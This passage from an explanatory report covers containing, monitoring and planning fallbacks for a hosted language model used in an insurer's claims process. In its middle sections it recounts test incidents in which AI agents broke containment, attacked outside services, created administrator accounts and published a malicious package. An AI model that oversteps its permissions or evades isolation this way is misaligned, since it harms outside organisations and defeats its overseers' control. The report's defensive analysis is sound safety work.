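The 300-euro threshold kept the loss just below the board's limit of 250,000 euros for a single failure, but only if somebody stopped the assistant within a day. Over three days, the loss would be almost three times the limit. A daily cap of 20,000 euros brings the three-day loss down to 60,000 euros.

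This cap would also delay legitimate claims. On an average day, about 240 claims are for 300 euros or less, and at 200 euros each they total 48,000 euros. The assistant could pay about 100 of them before reaching the cap, leaving 140 for staff to approve. At two minutes each, these approvals would take about 1,170 hours a year, or two-thirds of one person's time. A cap of 60,000 euros would avoid nearly all of this work and still keep the maximum loss within the board's limit. The insurer could reasonably start with 20,000 euros while it has little experience of the assistant and raise the cap later.

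If the cap resets at midnight, a hijacked assistant could pay out 20,000 euros just before midnight and another 20,000 just after. Applying the cap to total payments over the previous 24 hours avoids this.

Podala Narasimha extends caps to the number of tool calls, the number of changes, and the amount of text an agent sends through the model. For the insurer, a limit on files may matter most. The assistant has to open about 800 new claims a day, so the insurer could let it read no more than 1,000 files a day. A three-day breach would then expose at most 3,000 files, whereas an assistant with unlimited access might copy all 200,000 files from a year.

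These figures exclude payments that a person approves. A hostile model could keep drafting plausible overpayments above 300 euros, and the loss would depend on how many the staff rejected.

### Keeping the cap out of reach

The daily cap belongs in the payment system, like the 300-euro limit, because a component could change or bypass a cap within its reach. For example, if the claims application kept the running total, anyone who took over the application could reset it to zero. If the connector can also send instructions straight to the bank, the insurer has to close that route or cap it separately.

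A simpler arrangement is a separate bank account with no overdraft, which the finance department tops up to 20,000 euros each morning. As long as the assistant's credentials don't work for any other account, a fault in the payment software cannot cost more than the balance.

Podala Narasimha enforces some rules twice, once at the gateway through which the agent calls its tools and again in the system that carries out the change. The gateway has more information about each request. The second check still applies if an attacker with a stolen token bypasses the gateway.

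### Rollback and shut-off

Rollback limits lasting damage. The insurer can restore the classifier's previous file, correct the claim records and cancel any payments still on overnight hold. With the daily cap, cancelling the third day's 20,000 euros of held payments could reduce the loss from 60,000 to 40,000 euros.

To correct the records, the insurer needs a log of every change the assistant made under its own user account. Otherwise it would have to restore a backup from before the failure, which would also erase three days of staff work. Staff would also have to recheck about 2,400 claims, which at ten minutes each would occupy ten people for a week. The insurer cannot take back letters that have arrived, but it can ask for completed payments back and knows whom to ask, because the money went to bank accounts on its own policies.

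Shut-off limits the number of days in the formula. The insurer cannot restore an old version of the hosted model, so shut-off is also the closest it can get to rollback. Podala Narasimha wants a single, rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, ends its sessions, cuts its network connections and stops the program. If every route to a tool checks the agent's identity, revoking that identity should be enough to contain the agent even if the program keeps running.

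Somebody with the authority to use the switch has to be available. If the person on duty must first find the head of claims, a failure on Friday evening may last until Monday. A false alarm would mean perhaps a day of manual work for the insurer, which it can handle more easily than another day of a real failure.

An automatic switch, or circuit breaker, can act sooner. Podala Narasimha proposes one that suspends an agent after repeated refusals or repeated failed attempts at the same task, and passes the work to a person. It is mainly meant to stop runaway loops, which Podala Narasimha considers the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker.

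### Losses that no cap covers

Suppose the assistant emails one claimant's medical report to another claimant. The payment cap has no effect because the insurer spends nothing, and a rollback cannot undo the disclosure once the recipient has read the report. The limit on files reduces how many people are affected, but a claimant may lose their job over a single disclosed report. For this kind of failure, the insurer has to rely on its limits on what each component may read.

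Nor does the payment cap help policyholders whose claims the assistant undervalues.

A failed component can also harm outsiders. An attacker who controls the connector could send claimants fraudulent messages from the insurer's address, and the claimants who believed them might lose far more than 20,000 euros in total. A daily limit on messages would reduce these losses, though the insurer could not quantify the loss that remained.

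### Software of unknown provenance in medical devices

Engineers in other fields have long had to build safe systems from parts they could not verify. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls such parts software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. The term covers older software without adequate development records and generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, such as a commercial operating system.

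The standard allows manufacturers to use SOUP, but they must record the exact version, specify what they need it to do, and work out what could happen to a patient if it failed or gave unexpected results. For more hazardous uses, they must also review the supplier's published list of known faults. When they classify software by the harm it could cause, they must assume it will fail, because there is no agreed method for estimating the probability of a software failure.

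Protection outside the software can lower the software's classification and so reduce the work the standard requires. For example, an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein, may run on a bought operating system. If a separate circuit cuts the motor above a certain flow rate, a fault in the operating system cannot cause an overdose by running the motor too fast. Like the insurer's payment cap, the circuit must not depend on the component it guards against, so it cannot rely on the operating system to measure the flow.

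The standard's assumption that a component will fail applies well to AI, as does its practice of putting the protection outside that component. Other parts of the standard do not apply. A manufacturer can specify what it needs from an operating system's clock, but the insurer cannot write a complete specification for drafting a fair decision. Model providers also have no list of faults comparable to a software supplier's, because many faults are tendencies that appear only with certain inputs.

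### Run-time assurance in aircraft

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, covers functions too complex to verify by conventional means, including some that use machine learning. In its approach, run-time assurance, the complex function flies the aircraft while a simpler monitor checks that the aircraft stays within safe limits. If the aircraft is about to leave those limits, a switch transfers control to a simple recovery function, which might make a drone hover or land. Engineers must verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function thoroughly, but can then accept weaker evidence for the complex function.

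The monitor must hand control to the recovery function early enough for the drone to stop inside its permitted area. If detecting the problem and switching take half a second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second will travel 10 metres before the recovery function takes over. If that function can slow the drone by 4 metres per second every second, the drone needs another 50 metres to stop. Detection must therefore begin at least 60 metres before the edge of the area.

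For the claims assistant, the language model is the complex function. Ordinary software can check the payee, the amount and the daily total. If any of them is outside the limits, it can withdraw the assistant's authority to pay, send the claimant a standard acknowledgement and place the claim in a queue for staff. The overnight hold gives the software time to do this before the money leaves.

### When the aviation method works for AI

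This method requires a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without doing serious harm. The insurer must be able to define it in advance and reach it without the failed component. For payments, the safe state is an unpaid claim waiting for staff to review it. Waiting can still hurt claimants, since a family with a flooded kitchen may need money for a hotel that night, so the insurer must also set a deadline for reviewing urgent claims. Staff must be able to handle the extra work, or the queue will grow until the delays cause serious harm.

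The monitor also works only if it can measure a failure before the insurer sends the decision. Software can easily check the day's total against 20,000 euros, but it has no comparable way to measure whether a repair estimate is fair to the policyholder. A review of several hundred decisions can reveal a bias, but only after the insurer has sent them.

A second language model might judge fairness better than a simple rule and could be useful as an extra check. But it would not provide the aviation method's assurance, because nobody can verify the second model either.

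Some uses have no safe state. A chatbot that talks to people in distress could do harm by continuing, by falling silent or by sending a standard reply. Its operator could transfer the conversation to a trained person, if one is always available. Without such a person, the aviation method offers little help.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards, so the tests relied on containment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in a separate environment without direct internet access and obtained software packages through an internal service. OpenAI had also intended to isolate the agents from one another.

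METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of these agents communicated anyway, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model repository. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and accepted free use of its models but no payment. The counts are approximate because some of the agents' activity was missing from the data and the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI systems for much of the analysis.

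OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, the finding most relevant to an organisation that has downloaded a classifier. Hugging Face was then still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data. Nearly six weeks later, OpenAI's report confirmed that the agents had also reached some private datasets.

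Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials as part of its own response. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them.

Shut-off took much longer. An alert on 27 June had led OpenAI's staff to the tests, but the people on call advised against stopping them as unnecessary. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, then resumed its cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings during this period. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the active tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. It reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the internal research model's family, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. A deployer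 that revokes only the assistant's original account could likewise leave its other accounts active.

OpenAI has since added two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work, along with controls to stop a program from changing its own network limits. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services these programs can reach. The insurer should likewise treat its mail server and any internal package store as parts of the boundary that need their own protection.

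The incident is not a basis for estimating how often a model that drafts insurance letters would do something similar, because OpenAI had asked these models to attack software, and the one mainly responsible was an internal research model trained to be unusually persistent. According to OpenAI's own preliminary result, the software and instructions it uses in its products can make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer. That would lower the probability of an attack, but the maximum loss would still depend on what the model can reach.

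### Anthropic's tests without isolation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, the models had internet access from the start.

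In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of one organisation's production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Those affected included a security company the model had not targeted. In the remaining case, the model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

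The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. The two organisations it could contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic says that pre-test checks of every possible internet connection could have helped prevent the incidents. The insurer can easily make this check by trying to reach an outside address from the classifier's machine before launch and after every change to the network.

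Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, in which one of the same models took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment (behaviour contrary to what the developer intended). A customer with less access to the model than Anthropic has even more reason to plan for such a failure.

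The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry-wide pattern, though it no longer considers the risk hypothetical. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the insurer cannot apply that rate to its claims because these tests also told the models to break into systems. The more relevant finding is that both companies were wrong about their own containment, despite having far more expertise than most deployers.

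### What can still go wrong inside the limits

Podala Narasimha lists several risks that would remain even with all the protections in the Kubernetes design in place. An agent can do harm without breaking any rule. For example, the insurer's assistant could pay 290 euros on a claim worth 150. It could also mislead the staff who approve larger payments by leaving an important fact out of a draft.

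The connection to the hosted model must also stay open, so the insurer depends on its contract to limit what the provider does with the files it receives.

The software that isolates components and enforces rules may also have flaws. For most deployers it is another inherited component, and the insurer has to keep it up to date like the others.

The last risk is that the rules become inconsistent as the system changes. The insurer might open a second payment account for storm claims and forget to cap it. Podala Narasimha proposes testing each layer by switching off the ones above it and checking that it still prevents the harm. The insurer could do this in a copy of its system after every change, trying to make the assistant pay 301 euros on one claim and 20,001 euros in a day through every available route.

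## Monitoring a component whose workings are hidden

The daily cap limits the assistant's unattended payments to 20,000 euros, but the insurer can lose that amount every day until somebody notices the failure. Errors that stay within every limit can go on for much longer. Monitoring is meant to shorten that time. The insurer can't see how the hosted language model arrives at a draft, so it has to rely on the model's inputs, its outputs and what happens afterwards.

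### Signals available from outside

| Signal | What the insurer can record | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Number, type, length and format of documents | New kinds of claim, such as phone photographs, or text hidden in documents |
| Outputs | Labels, amounts, decisions, answers in the wrong format | A silent update, or a change in the claims |
| Actions | Payments, emails, files opened, requests that a limit blocked | A hijacked component, or a new function in the connector |
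| Errors found later | Complaints, reopened claims, staff corrections | A fall in quality that has already harmed somebody |
| Cost | The provider's charge per claim | Longer answers, a runaway loop or a different model |
| Delay | Time between request and answer | An overloaded service or a different model |

Most of these changes can also occur when no component has changed. A hailstorm, for example, raises the number of motor claims and the average payment within a day. The insurer therefore has to consider the signals together. If the outputs shift while the inputs look the same as last month, the component is the more likely cause.

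There is no standard for which signals a deployer should watch. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes six kinds of monitoring. For the insurer, these would cover wrong drafts (functionality), outages (operations), staff who approve payments without reading them (human factors), hidden instructions in documents (security), legal duties (compliance), and underpayment that affects a whole group of policyholders (large-scale impacts).

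Workshop participants told NIST that they had no standards to monitor against and were often unsure what to measure or how. They also complained of poor visibility into, for example, what outside applications do with the data they receive. Rao and colleagues collected these views and did not test any methods, so the insurer can use the six categories as a checklist but has to design its own monitoring.

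### Rerunning a fixed test set

A fixed test set removes the ambiguity about inputs, because the insurer sends the model the same claims every time. The method has four steps:

1. Choose settled claims and have staff agree on the correct result for each.
2. Run every claim through the model several times and record how often each answer occurs.
3. Repeat the run on a schedule, with the same instructions and settings.
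4. Compare the new answers with the first ones, and investigate if the difference exceeds a limit chosen in advance.

The repetition in the second step matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat the answers as a distribution and measure how much it changes. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's share. Suppose the model approves a claim in 90 of 100 runs, reduces it in 8 and rejects it in 2. A month later, the counts are 80, 15 and 5. The distance is half of 10 + 7 + 3 percentage points, or 0.10. It would be 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

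The results of this method can depend on how the prompt is worded and how the answers are scored. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a model to classify a borrower whose debt payments were 40% of income, which counted as medium risk under rules in the same prompt. They tried five wordings, and the share of correct answers depended strongly on the wording. With one, some answers began with "High risk" but ended with the correct classification. Accuracy for that wording was 100% if the researchers read the whole answer, but lower if they counted only the first classification. If the insurer changed its instructions or its scoring rule between runs, it could mistake the effect for a change in the model.

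The size of the test set depends on the change the insurer wants to notice. To compare an old error rate *p₁* with a new rate *p₂*, each sample needs about

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of noticing a real change of this size. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 cases in each sample.

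Rarer errors require far larger samples. To detect a rise in serious errors from 0.1% to 0.2%, the insurer would need about 23,500 claims in each sample, which is more than it receives in 29 working days. The test set can therefore track only common, minor errors, such as a wrong date or an overlooked document. The insurer has to assume that serious errors become more frequent when minor ones do, and this may be false. Like the rule of three, the calculation does not cover backdoors.

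The formula assumes two separate samples. When the insurer reruns the same claims, it can compare the old and new results for each claim, which usually takes fewer cases. If six results change from correct to incorrect and none changes the other way, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time.

Checking 1,140 drafts by hand at ten minutes each would take 190 hours per run. The insurer should therefore score only what ordinary software can compare with the agreed result, such as amounts, dates and decisions.

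NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the workshop findings, lists how often to monitor as an open question. The insurer can roughly estimate how often to rerun the set from its own limits. A failure costing 20,000 euros a day would reach the board's limit of 250,000 euros in under 13 days, so a weekly rerun is reasonable and a monthly one is too slow.

### Detecting a silent update

A provider can replace the model the day after a weekly test. Researchers have developed much cheaper probes that the insurer could run daily or even hourly. These probes detect that something has changed, but they do not measure whether the model has become better or worse at claims.

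The cheapest probe uses log probabilities. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and compared the average log probabilities over time. In laboratory tests, this comparison could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking the model 100 algebra questions.

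They then checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected models with published weights. The changes remain unconfirmed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The probe cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

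*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that needs only the text of a model's answers. With randomness set to its minimum, a model begins its answer to most prompts with the same token every time. For some prompts, two tokens are almost tied, and the first token varies. Even a tiny change to the model can alter how often each one appears. The tester sends many short prompts three times each, keeps those with varying answers, and records how often each token appears. If the proportions later change, the model has probably changed too. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints and easily found suitable prompts for most of them. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as other text-only methods.

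These prompts are specific to one model, so the insurer may have to find new ones after every update. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by sending the same ordinary prompts to every endpoint and comparing the answers statistically.

The insurer could run one of these probes daily and rerun its 1,140 claims whenever the probe detects a change. It should also keep the weekly test, because a probe that checks only the first token could miss a change that affects later ones, such as shorter answers at busy times.

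A fault that affects only some requests is harder to find. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a similar fault doubled the error rate from 2% to 4% on 16% of the insurer's requests, the overall rate would rise only to 2.32%. Detecting that rise would take about 32,400 cases per sample instead of 1,140.

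### Version labels and testing rights

The insurer already requests a dated version of the hosted model. It should also record the identifier returned with every answer, because a general product name may not identify the release. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name "deepseek-chat" had referred to ten documented releases over nineteen months.

Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and interfaces of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, and seven published quantitative safety results. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the safety evaluation.

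The insurer may also need permission to test. Six of the nine providers had terms that prohibited benchmarking, or that restricted competing products in ways that could discourage benchmarking. An insurer that reruns its own claims is not building a rival model, but it should get written permission for these tests before it makes risk acceptance depend on them.

### Which model a paid interface really serves

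A customer can also receive the wrong model from the first day. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models where the official service is unavailable or expensive. They identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three popular ones in depth.

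Of the 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. Another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, the official version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly, while the versions from the three resellers answered about 37% correctly.

Zhang and colleagues caution that poor accuracy shows that the service does not match the official one but does not prove substitution, because unstable servers could also cause it. A fingerprint that matches another model is stronger evidence of substitution, though still not proof. The results cover three unofficial services and provide no estimate for customers who buy directly from a provider. An insurer that buys directly could still depend on a reseller if the maker of its document archive uses one.

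A seller that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to catch. Honest providers also use different settings, which alter the text and can cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. It adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that remain unusual.

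The researchers tested the method on 26 endpoints they classified as honest, and at most 6.9% of audits at any endpoint raised a false alarm. They also simulated sellers that replaced 10% of answers. With 200 requests, the method detected the main substitute models in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the model and answer length. Two older tests detected no substitutions in the settings where the researchers compared the methods. But *API-TAIL* also failed completely in one case, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model from the developer's own platform and the answers were long.

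The insurer could easily afford such an audit, since 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in provider charges. But the auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so the method doesn't work if those weights are secret. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method that estimates from returned text alone what share of requests a gateway sends to a different model.

### Comparing drafts with real outcomes

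The insurer tracks the outcomes of real claims to see how the assistant performs on current work, because test claims gradually become outdated. For each claim, it records the draft decision, the amount, the model version and the date. It later adds any complaint, correction, reopened claim or recovered payment, and calculates the error rate by the month in which the assistant made the decisions.

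If policyholders typically take two months to complain, a March update that doubles the error rate will barely show in complaints by the end of March. The insurer should therefore compare complaints made within 60 days of a March decision with those made within 60 days of a January decision.

Outcomes also reveal only some errors. A policyholder who receives too little may never complain, and one who receives too much has no reason to. Rao and colleagues cite the same difficulty from the research literature: reliable correct answers are often late, costly or missing after deployment.

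Staff could fill part of this gap by fully reassessing 20 randomly chosen claims each day without seeing the assistant's draft. At ten minutes a claim, this would take about 830 hours a year. The insurer would need 57 working days to collect 1,140 cases, so it would learn of a rise from 2% to 4% nearly three months after it began. Sampling is therefore far too slow to catch theft in time, but it may be the only way to find a steady bias against some policyholders.

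### Screening live claims

Automated screening can find a problem before the insurer pays. Software, or a second AI model, gives every draft a suspicion score. The claims application holds any draft that scores above a set threshold, a staff member examines it, and the insurer records whether the alert was correct. The insurer then uses these records to adjust the threshold.

This method can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 200,000 claims a year contain a serious error, and the screen catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of correct claims. It will flag 90 claims with serious errors and about 4,000 correct ones, so only about one alert in 45 will point to a serious error.

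The alerts are still much better than a random search. Without the screen, staff would have to read 180,000 claims, on average, to find 90 errors.

If the assistant improves and makes only 10 serious errors a year, the number of alerts barely falls, because nearly all of them come from correct claims. Staff would still receive about 4,010 alerts, of which nine would be for serious errors. The table also shows a stricter screen, which catches fewer errors but causes fewer false alarms. The table's figures are based on ten minutes per alert.

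| Serious errors a year | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Real errors among them | Reviewer hours | Hours per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 2% | 4,090 | 90 | 680 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 90% | 2% | 4,010 | 9 | 670 | 74 |
| 100 | 70% | 0.5% | 1,070 | 70 | 180 | 2.5 |

At 40 euros an hour, the 680 hours in the first row cost about 27,000 euros, and stopping 90 errors that cost 1,500 euros each saves 135,000 euros. In the second row, the insurer spends almost as much to save 13,500 euros.

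An alert is worth reviewing if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds the cost of the review. With a loss of 1,500 euros and a review cost of about 6.70 euros, at least about one alert in 225 has to be real. For a claim of 20,000 euros, one in 3,000 would be enough. The insurer should therefore review large claims at a lower suspicion score than small ones. As in the earlier estimate, the loss should include what policyholders lose from wrong rejections.

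### How well reviewers catch errors

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise every real error the screen sends them. They receive about 16 alerts per working day, which is less than three hours of work, but they find a real error only about once in three days. At 10 errors a year, they would go more than five weeks between real errors and dismiss over 400 false alarms in that time.

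In laboratory studies of visual search, the kind of task that airport baggage screeners do, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Reading claim files is a different task, but the insurer has good reason to expect a similar effect. Rao and colleagues quote computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's warning that people reviewing AI systems in real time "may not be able to keep up" with their speed and complexity. His warning is a concern about large systems, not a measured miss rate, so the insurer cannot use it to estimate how many errors its own staff would miss.

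The insurer can measure how many flagged errors reviewers recognise by planting errors among the alerts, as it did when testing its controls. If the screen flags 90% of serious errors and reviewers recognise 75% of those, together they stop 90% × 75%, or about 68%. Improving review would then help more than improving the screen, since even a perfect screen would raise the combined share only to 75%.

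Planted errors may also help reviewers stay alert. Planting one a day would add about 40 hours of work a year and raise the share of alerts that contain an error from one in 45 to about one in 13. The insurer must make sure no planted case leads to a real payment or letter.

Reviewers also need enough time and the right to disagree. If the insurer judges them by how many alerts they close, they have a reason to dismiss every alert, and about 98% of those dismissals would be correct.

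### Automated reviewers that repeat what they read

A second AI model can also save reviewer hours by examining the alerts and passing on only the doubtful ones. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tests how well such a model works when it relies on reports from other AI agents.

In a simulated supply chain, six agents each handled one step, from certifying raw material to receiving goods at a shop. Each agent saw only the information its own company would have, and filed a report. In half the runs, Arslan planted a defect at one step, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. A different model, the auditor, then read the reports and tried to identify the step where the defect entered.

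Arslan preregistered the hypothesis that agents told they shared responsibility would raise the alarm less often, and that this effect would grow with the length of the chain. The results did not support it, but they showed that the auditor depended heavily on the agents' conclusions.

When the agents used GPT-4.1 Mini and none of them had named the true step, the auditor was right only 4.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible steps. In the same cases, the auditor was right 60.3% of the time when it read the original documents. Arslan then deleted only the clause in the reports that named the step an agent suspected, and the auditor's accuracy rose to 45.2%.

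Deleting the clause also removed useful information. When an agent had named the correct step, the auditor's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 55.7%. When the agents were wrong, the more capable auditors GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also did better without the clause, by 8.5 to 39 percentage points. In a second simulation of a software supply chain, the benefit was larger and there was no clear drawback.

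The auditor also rarely suspected a problem when no agent had raised an alarm. In a sample of 7,996 runs with no defect and no alarm, it made no accusations. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of runs with one agent model and 62.6% with the other. These percentages may not apply to an insurer, because both supply chains were artificial and the deletion test was exploratory. The replications still make the general pattern fairly convincing.

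The insurer's second model should therefore receive the claim documents and the policy, but not the first model's decision or reasons. It can work out its own amount, and ordinary software can compare the two amounts. This will probably cause more false alarms, and the insurer has to include the time spent checking them in its reviewer hours. Both models may also make the same mistake.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge the second model. If 2% of drafts contain an error, a model that agreed with every draft would be 98% accurate and catch nothing. The insurer should measure how many planted errors it catches and how many correct drafts it flags.

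### The privacy cost of logs

All these methods require records of the assistant's work. Full records would contain claimants' addresses, photographs of their homes and sometimes their medical details. A complete log would therefore be a second copy of the claims archive, and it might be easier to steal than the original.

Participants in the NIST workshops asked how they could review logs without invading users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of activity can still identify a person after names are removed. Privacy promises to customers may also prevent a firm from sharing logs with the provider when it investigates a fault.

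The insurer can reduce the problem by storing references instead of copies. For most claims, the log needs only the claim number, the model version, the decision, the amount, and hashes of the documents the model read. An investigator with permission can retrieve the documents from the archive and use the hashes to check that nobody has changed them. The insurer might keep full copies of the model's inputs and outputs only for the 5,000 claims in a year's random sample and the 4,090 alerts, which together make up less than 5% of all claims.

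Keeping less information makes some investigations harder. If somebody discovers a new trigger phrase, the insurer can search its full copies immediately but has to retrieve the other documents from the archive first. It also has to keep records long enough for errors to surface, so deleting everything after 30 days would prevent it from comparing them with outcomes.

Another drawback of a hosted screening model is that the insurer would be sending every claim file to a second provider. Recording how quickly staff close alerts is also a form of employee monitoring, so staff should know what the insurer records and why.

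### Alert thresholds that lead to an action

Workshop participants asked NIST for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction, and some said it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. An alert achieves little if nobody acts on it, as with OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

Abraham and Bucknall propose linking each kind of change in a hosted model to a specific duty for the provider. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as a filter would require disclosure within a fixed time. No provider has to follow this proposal, but the insurer can apply the same principle by deciding in advance how it will respond to each alert.

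Frequent tests need stricter thresholds. Even if the component never changes, a weekly test at the 5% level gives two or three false alarms a year, and an hourly one gives more than 400. In their study of log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if the measured shift was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. This rule prevents many false alarms but will miss smaller changes.

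The threshold should also depend on how much work the action creates for staff. Under the 20,000-euro cap, the assistant makes about 100 payments a day without staff approval. If the insurer withdraws that permission, staff need a little over three hours to approve them, so a fairly weak signal is enough to justify doing so. Taking the model out of the claims process creates at least a full day of manual work, so it should require stronger evidence.

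The numbers in the table follow from the earlier examples. If the first run of the test set contained 23 errors in 1,140 claims, a later run would need at least 39 errors for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With an average of 16 screening alerts a day, chance alone would produce a day with 30 or more alerts less than once a year.

| Signal | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Any change | The claims application stops unattended payments, and staff rerun the test set that day |
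| Daily change probe | Two alarms in a row | The same |
| Fixed test set | 39 errors or more, against 23 in the first run | Staff approve every payment until the risk manager has examined the new errors |
| Screening alerts | 30 or more in a day | The person on duty examines ten of them at once and may switch the assistant off |
| Planted errors | Screen and reviewers together stop fewer than two-thirds | The head of claims reconsiders the risk acceptance |
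| Blocked requests | Any attempt to change bank details, permissions or logs | The system revokes the assistant's credentials automatically |

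## Preparing for a component to change, fail or be withdrawn

Several of the insurer's alerts lead staff to take the hosted language model out of service. The provider can also withdraw it at a time the insurer does not choose. In either case, the insurer still has to handle another 800 claims that arrive the next working day.

A fallback plan sets out in advance what the deployer will do if a component changes, fails or is withdrawn. It lists the events that trigger it, names a person who can stop the service, and describes a reduced service that runs without the component. It also identifies a substitute the deployer has already tested, the records to preserve, and the deployer's rights to notice and technical help from the provider. Two incidents that began in June 2026 show how little warning a deployer may get.

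### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, which was 11:21 pm in central Europe.

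The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. An unnamed source quoted in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) said the company was given 90 minutes to comply. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that officials acted after learning of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness too narrow to justify a recall.

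The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Customers had been without it for about 19 days, 12 of them working days for a European insurer. Those who used it through a cloud company waited slightly longer.

The research firms Gartner, in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, and Forrester, in *Total Recall*, judged the immediate damage from the suspension to be limited, because few companies could have built much on a model that was three days old. Their account is more convincing than NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, which described a shock to thousands of businesses and quoted a software executive on how such a shutdown can disrupt whole processes. A typical effect was probably the one reported in Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks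 after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*, where a health research team abandoned its plan to evaluate Fable 5 and went back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The same order a year after release could have done far more harm.

Buying the model through a second host would not have kept it available, because Amazon's cloud business also revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

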